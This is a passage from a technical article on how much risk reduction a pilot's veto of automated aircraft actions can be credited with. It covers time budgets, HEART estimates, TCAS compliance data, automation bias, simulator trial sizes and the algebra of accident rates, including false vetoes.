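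Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, three engineers active in the International Society of Automation, argue for a credit of more than ten. They think a well-designed safety alarm with a separate display could reach 100. Their examples are a light outside a shed that may contain a deadly atmosphere and a horn that signals an evacuation because of toxic gas. People can respond to either without working out what has gone wrong.

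They also describe conditions in which the credit may fall to one, meaning no risk reduction. An operator who gets more than 12 alarms an hour on average, or who spends over 5% of the time facing more than ten alarms in ten minutes, may be too stressed to be credited. False alarms have a similar effect, because operators stop believing alarms as the share of false ones rises towards half. A site that does not monitor its alarms may not earn any credit, since it cannot know whether its operators face these conditions.

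The 2013 conference paper is more cautious. In its example calculations, the equipment alone failed to deliver the alarm function with a probability of 0.045, or 0.024 with more reliable hardware. Even with a perfect operator, the credit would be only about 22 or 42, respectively. To reach the usual credit of ten with the less reliable equipment, the operator could fail no more than about one time in 18, because the equipment already accounts for nearly half of the permitted failure probability of 0.1. Where nobody has reviewed the alarms or shown that the alarm system performs acceptably, the paper recommends assuming a failure probability of at least 0.5, which limits the credit to two.

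Some engineers object to grading people like this. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, argues that IEC 61511 deals with complete automatic functions, and that applying its levels to parts of them leads to absurdities such as a "SIL 3 operator". It would rather have engineers design alarms to alarm standards.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. A credit of 100 is conceivable when people only have to hear a horn and walk away, while a credit of one is realistic for an operator facing a screen full of unreviewed alarms. Vetoing a wrong action is usually harder than responding to a horn, so the arguments for credits above ten give little support for crediting a veto that highly.

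### Why a veto is harder to credit than an alarm response

Operators are trained to respond to a high-level alarm, which means that a tank is too full, by stopping the filling. When an automatic action is announced, pilots learn only what the aircraft is about to do. An A350 would begin the same countdown to a descent whether the cabin had lost pressure or a faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that it had. To veto a descent triggered by a faulty sensor, the pilots have to notice an error that the system has not flagged.

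Training is harder for the same reason. An airline cannot teach pilots to cancel whenever they hear the announcement, because they would then cancel the descents they need. The procedure has to let them distinguish needed descents from unneeded ones. Without an independent pressure reading, they have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault during the countdown, and Bridges excludes the diagnosis of novel faults from LOPA credit.

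A veto more closely resembles a second person checking someone else's work, for which the PSLG guidance has separate rules. These rules are based on the question of why a checker would spot an error that the person who did the work missed. Suppose a worker opens the wrong valve and then tells a colleague which valve to check. The colleague can correctly confirm that the valve is open, but the check has no value because the mistake was in choosing the valve. It also has no value if both people used the same incorrect document.

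PSLG sorts checks into four levels of dependency and deliberately assigns no error probabilities to them. The cockpit examples below illustrate how the levels might apply to an unnecessary automatic descent.

| Dependency | The checker's position | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Has no reason to find an error that the first person missed | The pilot sees only the sensor reading that triggered the descent |
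| High | Can work out the right action independently, but shares a link or is likely to make the same error | The pilot has a second sensor, but the same maintenance mistake may have affected both |
| Moderate | Has a weak link to the first person or a moderate chance of making the same error | The second sensor is separate, but the pilot is inclined to trust the automation |
| Low | Is sufficiently independent and makes a check designed to expose the error | The second sensor is separate, and the pilot has practised comparing the readings before the countdown ends |

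Only the low-dependency case looks like a good candidate for the full factor of ten. The complete-dependency case should get no credit, however quickly the pilot can press the button. The cases in between need a specialist's estimate, and the PSLG guidance advises claiming nothing if in doubt.

Trust also weakens checks between people. According to PSLG, checkers may assume that an experienced colleague has done the job correctly, while the colleague may take less care because someone will check. Both effects could occur with a veto. Pilots who have seen only correct announcements have good reason to believe the next one, and a manufacturer may put less effort into preventing errors that it expects pilots to catch.

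Better automation can leave pilots with less practice at catching its errors. Suppose one announced descent in 1,000 is wrong and a pilot sees two announcements a year. That pilot would encounter a wrong descent about once in 500 years, so all practice at catching one would have to come from a simulator.

A designer could make the task easier by adding a monitor that compares two independent pressure sensors and warns the pilot when they disagree. The pilot would then be responding to an alarm, so the assessor could use the rules for alarms. But if the monitor could also identify the faulty sensor, it could block the descent by itself and would get most of the credit. The pilot would add the most risk reduction when the sensors disagree and only a person can find out which one is right.

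### A time budget in seconds

A human safeguard that passes every other test can still be disqualified for being too slow. Bridges adds up the time to detect the problem, decide what to do and complete the response. If the total exceeds the time available before the point of no return, the safeguard is invalid and its credit is one, meaning no risk reduction. Kemble states that the action must also have time to take effect.

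For process plants, Bridges usually wants more than five minutes for a response made entirely from a control room and more than ten if someone has to go into the plant. He allows experts to approve a failure probability of 0.1 on judgement alone only if operators have at least 15 minutes, among other conditions. By that standard, a cockpit veto lasting seconds could not earn credit without calculations or test data.

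Applying the same limits in minutes to aircraft would be too strict, because pilots sit at the controls and rehearse some responses until they can begin them within seconds. Bridges notes that operators normally take less than a minute to decide how to respond to the alarms a site would credit. The method of adding up the time for each step works on any timescale.

Suppose an aircraft's automatic system alerts the pilot that it is about to turn to avoid traffic that is not there. The turn would take the aircraft towards high ground. The pilot has an independent traffic display and a practised procedure for checking it. The times below are invented for illustration. In this example, the veto window ends when the cancellation must have taken effect, so it includes the time the aircraft takes to respond.

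| Step | Time needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the announcement | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Understand that the turn is wrong | 2.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Decide to cancel it | 1.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Press the button | 0.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Aircraft responds | 1.0 s | 7.0 s |

A 4-second window closes just as the pilot understands that the turn is wrong. The veto therefore cannot be credited with any risk reduction, even though the aircraft has a cancel button and the pilot knows how to use it. Cutting the aircraft's response time to zero would not help, because the pilot's response alone takes 6 seconds.

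With a 10-second window, the pilot finishes with three seconds to spare, so the veto passes the time test. Before crediting it with a tenfold risk reduction, the assessor still has to estimate how often real pilots would finish in time and make the right decision.

Three seconds is a small margin. If the pilot is reading a checklist and takes five seconds to notice the announcement, the total rises to 10.5 seconds and the veto fails. Under the PSLG guidance, analysts should consider the worst-case time, including for inexperienced operators and for experienced ones who have never seen the alarm. Bridges usually wants the allowed response time to be no more than half the time before the consequences occur, and by that rule a seven-second response would need a 14-second window.

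A pilot already watching the traffic display might cancel a wrong turn within four seconds, but to claim credit for this, the manufacturer would have to show that pilots are always watching the display when a wrong turn could occur.

### Checklist

The assessor should answer these questions separately for each wrong action and each cause. If any answer is no, the veto gets a credit of one for that cause, unless a specialist analysis justifies a higher credit. If every answer is yes, the assessor can estimate the probability that the veto fails, and the credit is normally at most ten.

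1. Does the safety case state exactly which wrong action the pilot is supposed to stop, and what causes it?
2. Can the pilot recognise the error using information that the same cause has not corrupted?
3. Did the error originate with something other than the pilot or a close colleague?
4. Do the announcement and the cancel control still work when the fault is present?
5. Will the pilot notice the announcement among the other alerts likely at that moment?
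6. Does a written procedure explain both when to cancel and when to let the action continue?
7. Do pilots regularly practise with correct and incorrect actions, without knowing in advance which they will get?
8. Will a pilot always be present, conscious and free to respond when this error can occur?
9. Can the slowest pilot the operator expects to have on duty complete every step, with time for the aircraft to respond?
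10. Does cancelling the action leave the aircraft in a state that the pilot can manage safely?
11. Is this the only place in the assessment that counts the pilot's intervention against this error?
12. Could an outside auditor confirm these answers from records of tests, training and operations?

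## How to estimate how often the human will stop a wrong action

Once a veto passes the checklist, the assessor still has to estimate its failure probability, using published tables of human error rates, simulator trials or service records. The tables are quick and cheap to use, but they describe general tasks rather than the specific cockpit. Simulator trials measure the actual task, but usually with few pilots, who suspect that something is about to go wrong. Service records show how pilots behave on ordinary flights, but the automation should take wrong actions so rarely that collecting enough data takes years.

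A sensible order is to use the tables to check whether a claim is plausible, test it in trials, and correct it from service records once the aircraft is flying.

### An estimate from tables

Human reliability analysis is the general name for methods that estimate human error. According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, these methods all assume that every task has some chance of failure even in the best achievable conditions, and that worse conditions raise that chance. A review for HSE identified 72 potentially relevant tools and acronyms and excluded 37 from further investigation.

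HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985 and is one of the quicker methods. The analyst first chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a base rate of failure. A routine, highly practised, rapid task has a base rate of 0.02, while a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill has a base rate of 0.16. The analyst then lists the conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what share of the maximum effect applies:

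failure probability = base rate × [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1], with one bracket for each condition

A share of zero leaves the probability unchanged, and a share of one applies the full multiplier. If the calculated probability exceeds one, the analyst treats failure as certain.

In the earlier example, an aircraft announces a turn to avoid traffic that is not there. If the pilot has ten seconds to cancel the turn, an analyst might treat the veto as a routine, highly practised task and then adjust for three conditions. The multipliers below come from *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016). The shares are invented for illustration.

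| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share that applies | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Distraction | 4 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

0.02 × 3 × 2 × 2.6 = 0.31

On this estimate, the pilot would miss about three wrong turns in ten, and the veto would earn a credit of 3.2.

Other analysts could reach very different answers for the same pilot and the same ten seconds. One might argue that regular simulator practice removes the unfamiliarity, which gives a failure probability of 0.12 and a credit of about 8. Another might argue that the chosen task type already describes a rapid task, so adding a shortage of time counts time pressure twice. Removing that factor instead gives 0.10 and a credit of almost 10. A third might classify deciding whether a machine is wrong as a complex task, which has a base rate of 0.16. With only the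 factors for time and distraction applied, the failure probability is then 0.96 and the veto barely reduces the risk.

Nuclear regulators have tested how much such differences matter. In a study described by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), thirteen teams used thirteen methods to predict how crews would perform in a nuclear plant simulator. All the teams had the same information, including the answers to one another's questions. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) is the full report of a later American study, in which several teams applied each method so that researchers could separate the analyst's effect from the method's. Estimates vary with both the analyst and the method. In a European exercise in the 1980s, the organisers needed three rounds before the teams were analysing the same task closely enough to compare their results.

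An assessor can reduce this spread by giving every analyst the same wrong action and the same answers to the five classification questions. It also helps to have two analysts work separately and to report both results. If one gets 0.10 and the other 0.96, the average is not useful, and they should find out why they disagree.

It is safer to use HEART to compare designs than to estimate a single failure probability. In the example, a longer window that removed the time pressure would cut the failure probability to about a third, from 0.31 to 0.10. Analysts who disagree about the base rate can still agree on that proportional reduction, as long as neither estimate has reached the maximum of one.

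The evidence behind the multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and other sources, and found 180 papers that met their criteria, such as at least ten participants per condition and usable error data. They concluded that 32 of the 38 original conditions could stay as they were, in some cases because no new evidence had challenged them. They revised the other six and added two more, distraction and time of day. The multiplier for having more people present than the task needs rests on three studies, one of which compared people who took a driving test alone with people who took it in pairs.

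They also excluded studies that measured only reaction time, because turning a delay into an error rate requires extra assumptions. When the human has only a few seconds to veto, success depends heavily on reaction time, so a HEART estimate cannot replace the time budget.

Time of day is easier to include. According to Bell and Williams, human reliability is highest around 16:00 and lowest around 03:00, when people make about 2.4 times as many errors. If pilots failed with probability 0.12 in mid-afternoon, the same pilots might fail with probability 0.29 around 03:00, and the credit would fall from about 8 to about 3.5.

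### Why people miss a reliable machine's errors

The three factors in the example leave out the human's trust in a machine that is nearly always right. Psychologists distinguish two overlapping effects of such trust. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following the system's advice and disregarding evidence that the advice is wrong.

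In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught about a third of these when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the engine display, and they detected the failures very well in both conditions.

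The problem therefore arose when people had other work to do and the automation behaved consistently, both of which are normal in a cockpit. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later found that people became worse at catching failures as the automation became more reliable. If the probability that a person misses a failure is measured on an early prototype that often makes mistakes, it may therefore be too low for the finished product.

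Experience does not remove the effect. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the aid missed a conflict near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the aid.

In these experiments the automation missed something, whereas a veto has to stop wrong actions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator with a false engine fire message that other cockpit indications did not support. All the pilots who responded to the message shut the engine down. Yet in interviews the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine on such a message alone, but would reduce it to idle. Interviews and questionnaires are therefore weak evidence that a human will veto a wrong action.

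A second person may not help much either. In other experiments, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. An assessor who estimates a failure probability of 0.2 for one pilot should not square it to get 0.04 for two.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants choose driving routes with the help of an expert system, at levels from no automation to full automation, and then continue after the system failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure than those who had worked manually. They had perceived the facts of the situation but understood them less well. This loss of understanding was smaller at intermediate levels, which kept people involved in the choice.

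The expert system in this experiment failed openly, so participants knew they had to take over. A pilot facing a wrong action has to discover the failure first. The results therefore apply most directly to an override, where the pilot must also fly the aircraft afterwards. They suggest budgeting extra time for a pilot who has been watching passively.

Recent studies of AI advice show similar behaviour. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, but they scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 24 percentage points.

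Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A cockpit veto could have the same weakness if cancelling an action leaves the pilots with a lot of work, such as replanning the route. Both studies show that people can accept bad advice even when they are free to reject it, but neither gives a failure probability for a cockpit veto, because doctors and data labellers work under different conditions from pilots.

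### How pilots respond to collision warnings

Airliners provide a large body of field data on urgent human responses. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, tracks nearby aircraft and issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, when it predicts a possible collision. On most aircraft the manoeuvre happens only if the pilot flies it, so the pilot is not vetoing an automated action. The data still show how often trained pilots respond correctly within seconds.

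*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial advisories, or about one every 7,000 hours. The study assessed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, since a shorter advisory might not give the pilot time to respond.

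The study used two definitions of a correct response. Method A checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed within eight seconds. Method B allowed the pilot five seconds to react, plus the time the aircraft needed to reach that speed at an acceleration of 0.25 g. A level aircraft told to descend needs 3.1 seconds after the pilot reacts, or 8.1 seconds in total, so even a textbook response could narrowly fail method A.

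| Advisories followed correctly | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Method B | 55.0% | 53.7% |

Method B also identified weak responses, in which the aircraft moved the right way but too slowly. These made up another 31.4% at eight seconds. The two methods differed most in the share of pilots who appeared to do the opposite of the system's instruction. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, that share at eight seconds was 34% under method A and 1% under method B.

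The estimated failure probability depends on how the risk assessor defines success. Counting only correct responses at eight seconds gives a failure probability of 0.62 under method A and 0.45 under method B, or credits of 1.6 and 2.2. Counting weak responses as successes under method B lowers the failure probability to about 0.14, a credit of 7, which is still above 0.1, the lowest failure probability that process safety allows. Success is simpler to define for a veto, because the cancellation either takes effect in time or does not, but the assessor should still choose the definition before looking at the results.

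Responses to climb and descend advisories were worse than average. At most 33% met the standard under either method, at any time checked. When the system strengthened or reversed its first instruction, pilots failed to react correctly in over half of cases. A second announcement that changes the first is hard for any human safeguard to handle, and a veto system may produce one if it revises its plan during the countdown.

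Some flights had no resolution advisories for pilots to follow. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% flew for at least five minutes in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no resolution advisories. The crew had probably selected the wrong mode in most of these cases. Another 1.4% flew with TCAS out of service, switched off or not installed. If a veto were likewise unavailable on 2% of flights, its failure probability could not fall below 0.02, however good the pilots were.

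Pilots ignore some advisories by mistake and others deliberately. In the United States they may decline one if they think following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an earlier finding that 51% of American advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Another 12% occurred during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly side by side. A pilot who looks out of the window and rejects such an advisory is doing roughly what a veto requires.

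Radar data look the same for that pilot and for one who missed the advisory, and the European study did not investigate the reasons. Failing to follow an advisory can have serious consequences. In another review, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, analysed 90 incidents in which aircraft came too close together en route. Seven were in the most severe class, and in two of those a pilot had failed to follow an advisory and only luck prevented a collision.

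### Why an average response rate can mislead

Londner and Moss examined 80,955 American climb and descend advisories from 2008 to 2016. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisory called for 1,500. By this standard, which is more lenient than the European one, pilots complied 56% of the time.

The response rate depended strongly on the situation. It was 62% outside parallel approaches. It fell to 29% when the advisory told pilots to reverse their current climb or descent, and to 7% when this happened on a parallel approach. A statistical model that combined five features of each encounter gave response probabilities from about 4% to over 99%.

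In simulations of almost four million dangerous encounters, the calculated collision risk was lower when every pilot facing a climb or descend advisory had the same average chance of responding than when the chance was specific to each encounter. The average was too high for the encounters in which a response would have helped most.

The same thing can happen with a veto. Suppose that 90 of every 100 wrong actions are obvious and pilots miss 5% of them, while the other 10 are subtle and pilots miss 80% of them. Pilots then miss 4.5 obvious and 8 subtle actions, so the overall failure probability is 0.125 and the credit appears to be 8. But if the obvious actions would have done no harm, only the subtle ones matter, and the credit for those is 1.25. This is another reason to assess each dangerous wrong action separately, and the assessor should weight each estimate by how often that action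 occurs.

### What changed when the autopilot flew the advisory

Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. The manoeuvre goes ahead without the crew's approval, but they monitor it and can take over at any time. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, another SKYbrary article, the aircraft begins the manoeuvre within three to five seconds. All A350s and A380s have the function, and in September 2021 about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft had it enabled.

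The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study by a European air traffic research partnership, modelled the effect of extending automatic responses to all aircraft with TCAS. It measured the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. The baseline assumed that 20% of pilots did not respond and the rest responded exactly as the designers intended.

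| Who flies the advisory | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Pilots, with 20% not responding | 32.3% |
| Autopilot after 4 seconds, on every advisory | 12.5% |
| Autopilot after 4 seconds, but the same 20% still do not follow | 30.9% |
| Autopilot after 7 seconds, and the same 20% still do not follow | 38.6% |

The first two rows reduce risk by factors of about 3 and 8. A more precise manoeuvre alone reduced the ratio only to 30.9%, so almost all of the improvement came from following more advisories. If the pilots who used to ignore advisories overrode the autopilot instead, the benefit would nearly disappear. A slow autopilot could do worse than the pilots, and the study recommended a delay of no more than four seconds.

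Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of advisories in an analysis of more than 130,000 in-service A350 and A380 flights. Disconnecting it in the other 9% was not necessarily a mistake, since a crew can also fly the advisory correctly by hand.

The 91%, which Airbus takes as a sign of confidence in the function, does not measure the override's value. Crews would produce such a figure whether they checked each manoeuvre or accepted whatever the autopilot did. To tell which they did, we would need to know how many of the manoeuvres were wrong and how many of those the pilots stopped.

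*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), a flight simulator study, suggests that results may also depend on the type of manoeuvre. Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Automatic responses increased full compliance overall, but the share of time in compliance dropped sharply for crossing climbs, in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

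The TCAS data are better evidence for automating a response that is usually right than for relying on a human to stop one that is wrong. They can still be used to check optimistic estimates. An assessor who claims that, in 95% of cases, pilots will recognise an unfamiliar machine error and cancel it within eight seconds should explain why these pilots would do so much better than pilots following a familiar instruction.

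### How many trials a claim needs

A simulator trial can test the veto itself. Suppose that pilots fail to stop a wrong action with probability p. The chance that they stop n wrong actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be:

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

If the human has a 0.1 probability of failing to stop each wrong action, the probability of stopping all 29 in a test is 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, just below 5%. A test with 29 wrong actions and no failures therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the failure probability is below 0.1. With 28 wrong actions the figure is 5.2%, which is slightly too high. A claim of 0.01 needs 299 wrong actions without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. When a test has no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is roughly three divided by the number of wrong actions.

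Each failure raises the number needed:

| Failures in the trial | Trials needed to support a probability below 0.1 | Trials needed to support a probability below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The team should decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If it planned 29 trials, had one failure and then kept adding trials until the result looked good, the stated confidence would no longer hold.

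A good design can also fail a small test that allows no failures. Pilots who fail one time in 20 have only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure (0.95²⁹ = 0.23). A manufacturer that expects a failure probability of 0.05 would do better to plan a larger test that allows some failures.

All these numbers assume independent trials. One pilot who cancels 29 wrong turns mainly shows what that pilot can do, and after the first one the pilot knows what to look for. The strongest design uses 29 pilots who each face one unexpected wrong action. They should represent the people who will fly the aircraft, including less experienced and tired pilots, not only the manufacturer's test pilots.

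The trials must also test the same kind of error. If a team divides 30 trials equally among five causes and sees no failures, it has only six trials for each cause. Six successes support a failure probability below 0.39, or a credit of about 2.5. The pooled result supports a credit of ten only for an equal mixture of the five causes, which may be very different from the mixture in service.

Waiting for service data avoids the artificial setting but can take a long time. If a fleet flies three million hours a year and produces one wrong action per million hours, collecting 29 will take almost ten years. The operator must also record the vetoes that succeed. Incident reports alone would overrepresent the failures, or miss them if nothing bad happened, so the aircraft should automatically log every announcement and cancellation. Someone must then decide whether each action was right.

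### Pilots who expect a fault

People in a trial of a veto button can guess that they will have to use it, so they watch the automation more closely than they would on their hundredth uneventful flight and are more willing to believe it is wrong. Both effects make the measured probability that they fail to stop a wrong action too low.

Signal detection theory explains the second effect. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes how the theory models people detecting a signal in noise by separating sensitivity from response bias. For a veto, sensitivity is how well the pilot can tell wrong actions from right ones, and bias is how much evidence the pilot wants before pressing the button.

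The theory can show how much the bias might matter. In the calculation below, the evidence for wrong and right actions follows two bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart. The pilot knows how often the machine is wrong and chooses the threshold that minimises the total number of mistakes. Only the share of wrong announcements changes from row to row.

| Share of announcements that are wrong | Wrong actions the pilot stops | Right actions the pilot cancels |
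|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

The pilot's eyesight, knowledge and instruments are the same in every row. But when nearly every announcement is right, ambiguous signs of an error are much more likely to come from the pilot's misreading than from a machine error, so it makes sense to let the action continue. A trial in which half of the announcements were wrong would give a credit of about 6, but in service, with one wrong announcement in 100, the credit would be 1.1.

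More reliable automation is still safer in this model. Reducing wrong announcements from one in 10 to one in 100 lowers unstopped wrong actions from 54 to 9 per 1,000 announcements. This is a sixfold reduction, whereas an assessor who assumed a constant probability of veto failure would predict a tenfold one.

Real pilots would not treat the two mistakes as equally bad if one of them could kill everyone on board. If missing a wrong action is 100 times as bad as cancelling a right one, the pilot in the bottom row should stop 44% of wrong actions and cancel 1.6% of right ones. But cancelling an emergency descent that is needed can be just as deadly as missing a wrong action. These figures illustrate a mechanism and can't replace trial data, but they show why a trial also has to report false vetoes, since a pilot who cancelled everything would stop every wrong action.

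The trial team can reduce this bias by describing the session as general training or an evaluation of the whole cockpit, and by placing a single wrong action late in a long flight with normal work to do. It can also include many correct announcements, and use only each pilot's response to the first wrong one to estimate the failure probability. Responses to later wrong announcements can still show whether the controls work and how long a prepared pilot needs.

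A trial usually cannot match the real error rate. If one announcement in 1,000 is wrong, a trial would need about 29,000 announcements to produce 29 wrong ones. The assessor should therefore treat even a well-disguised trial as a favourable estimate, and claim less risk reduction than its upper limit on the failure probability allows. If 29 surprised pilots all cancel in time, the assessor can infer a failure probability below 0.1 for pilots in that simulator. Entering 0.2 for the airline fleet, which gives a credit of five, leaves some room for the difference between the simulator and the fleet.

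## How to calculate the reliability the automation must reach

An assessor who has estimated the veto failure probability can calculate how often the automation may take a wrong action. Multiplying the rate of wrong actions by this probability underestimates the accident rate, and so permits too many wrong actions, because it omits accidents that happen when the automation misses a necessary action or the pilot cancels one.

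### The accident rate, term by term

For example, pilots may be able to veto an automatic descent. While the cabin pressure is normal, the automation announces wrong descents at a rate of W per flight hour. The pilots fail to stop each one with probability u, the veto failure probability, so wrong descents go ahead at a rate of W × u per flight hour.

The cabin really loses pressure at a rate of D per flight hour. The automation misses a fraction m of these events, and the pilots fail to make good a missed descent with probability r. In the remaining fraction, 1 − m, the automation correctly announces a descent, and the pilots cancel it with probability x. If every uncorrected error causes an accident, the accident rate A is:

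A = W·u + D·[m·r + (1 − m)·x]

W and D are rates per hour and the other quantities are probabilities, so every term is a rate per hour. The false-veto probability x should include only cancellations that the pilots do not correct in time, because a pilot who cancels a descent, notices the mistake and descends by hand before anyone is harmed has not caused an accident.

Process safety engineers often draw this kind of calculation as an event tree. In *Designing issues of the alarm system in context of functional safety*, Kosmowski (2015) multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probabilities of the control system, the operator and the automatic shutdown. He suggests 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively, to reach an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁴. His tree has a branch for an operator who fails to act, but none for an operator who stops a working safeguard. A veto makes the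 second failure possible, so the tree for a system with a veto needs a branch for it.

### Solving for the limit

To find the highest permissible rate of wrong actions, set A equal to the safety target T and solve for W:

largest W = (T − D·[m·r + (1 − m)·x]) / u

The values below are invented for illustration. Counting events over 100 million flight hours makes the sum easier to follow.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | In 100 million flight hours |
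|---|---|---|
| T, safety target | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10 accidents allowed |
| D, real losses of pressure | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1,000 |
| m, missed descents | 0.001 | 1 |
| r, missed descents that pilots do not make good | 1 | 1 accident |
| x, needed descents that pilots cancel | 0.002 | 2 accidents |
| u, wrong descents that pilots do not stop | 0.1 | 1 in every 10 |

The missed descent and the two cancelled ones account for three of the ten accidents allowed, which leaves seven for wrong descents. Since the pilots fail to stop one wrong descent in ten, the automation may announce 70 of them, a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

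Without a veto, the pilots could neither stop a wrong descent nor cancel a needed one, so u would be 1 and x would be 0. The missed descent would still account for one of the allowed accidents, so the automation could make nine wrong descents, or 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The veto therefore relaxes the requirement by a factor of 70/9, or about 7.8, less than the factor of 10 an assessor would claim by using 1/u alone.

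The number of wrong descents the automation can be allowed is very sensitive to u. Using SPAR-H, another method of human reliability analysis, Kosmowski estimated the error probability for one operator task as 0.5 with the existing design and 0.05 after improvements to the procedures and the interface. With those values, the automation in this example would be allowed 14 and 140 wrong descents, respectively. In process safety, analysts could use 0.05 only after a formal assessment.

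The value of r matters little here because the automation rarely misses a descent. If it missed one in 100, there would be ten missed descents, and those alone would use up the whole target if pilots never stepped in. If pilots successfully stepped in nine times out of ten, the limit would return to about 70. An assessor would need separate evidence that pilots can do this, since noticing that nothing has happened is a different task from judging an announcement.

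### Errors that do not always cause accidents

Many wrong descents would end with nothing worse than a fright and a delay. To allow for this, the assessor can multiply each term by the probability that the error causes an accident:

A = W·u·h₁ + D·[m·r·h₂ + (1 − m)·x·h₃]

Here h₁ applies to wrong descents that go ahead, h₂ to missed descents and h₃ to cancelled ones. Suppose that only one wrong descent in 100 ends in an accident, while the other two errors always do. The automation may then announce up to 7,000 wrong descents per 100 million hours with a veto, or make up to 900 without one. Both limits are 100 times higher, so the relief is still 7.8.

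Changing h₃ does affect the relief. If half of the crews who wrongly cancelled a descent survived, false vetoes would cause one accident instead of two. The limit would rise to 80 and the relief to 8.9.

The assessor must estimate h₁ from the wrong descents that pilots fail to stop, because these may be more dangerous than average. If stopping a wrong descent can cause harm, for instance through an abrupt recovery, the sum needs another term for that harm. Each less severe outcome must also meet its own target.

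### Why a few false vetoes matter so much

In the example, pilots face 1,000 real pressure losses for every 70 wrong announcements, so even a small tendency to cancel does a lot of harm. The table varies x and keeps the other illustrative values.

| False-veto probability x | Wrong descents allowed in 100 million hours | Relief compared with no veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.002 | 70 | 7.8 |
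| 0.005 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 0.008 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | None: target missed | None |

At a false-veto probability of 0.01, the pilots cancel ten needed descents and the automation misses one. That makes 11 accidents against a target of ten, even if the automation never announces a wrong descent. If it also never missed a needed descent, the total would be ten, leaving no room for a single wrong descent. The manufacturer cannot solve this by improving the automation, and has to reduce false vetoes or remove the veto.

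A veto lowers the accident rate only if it prevents more accidents than it causes:

W·(1 − u) > D·(1 − m)·x

With the original values, the veto prevents as many accidents as it causes when the automation makes about 2.2 wrong descents in 100 million hours. If the automation made only one, the pilots would prevent 0.9 accidents and cause two. A veto that reduces accidents when the automation is mediocre can therefore increase them once the automation is very good. There may still be reasons to keep the veto, such as faults that W omits because nobody foresaw them, but the assessor could not use these numbers to claim credit for it.

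Showing that x is small is also much harder than showing that u is small. Observing 29 wrong actions without a failure can support a claim that u is below 0.1, but a claim that x is below 0.002 needs 1,497 correct announcements without a false veto. At the rate assumed here, a fleet flying three million hours a year would have 30 real pressure losses a year, so collecting 1,497 correct announcements would take about 50 years.

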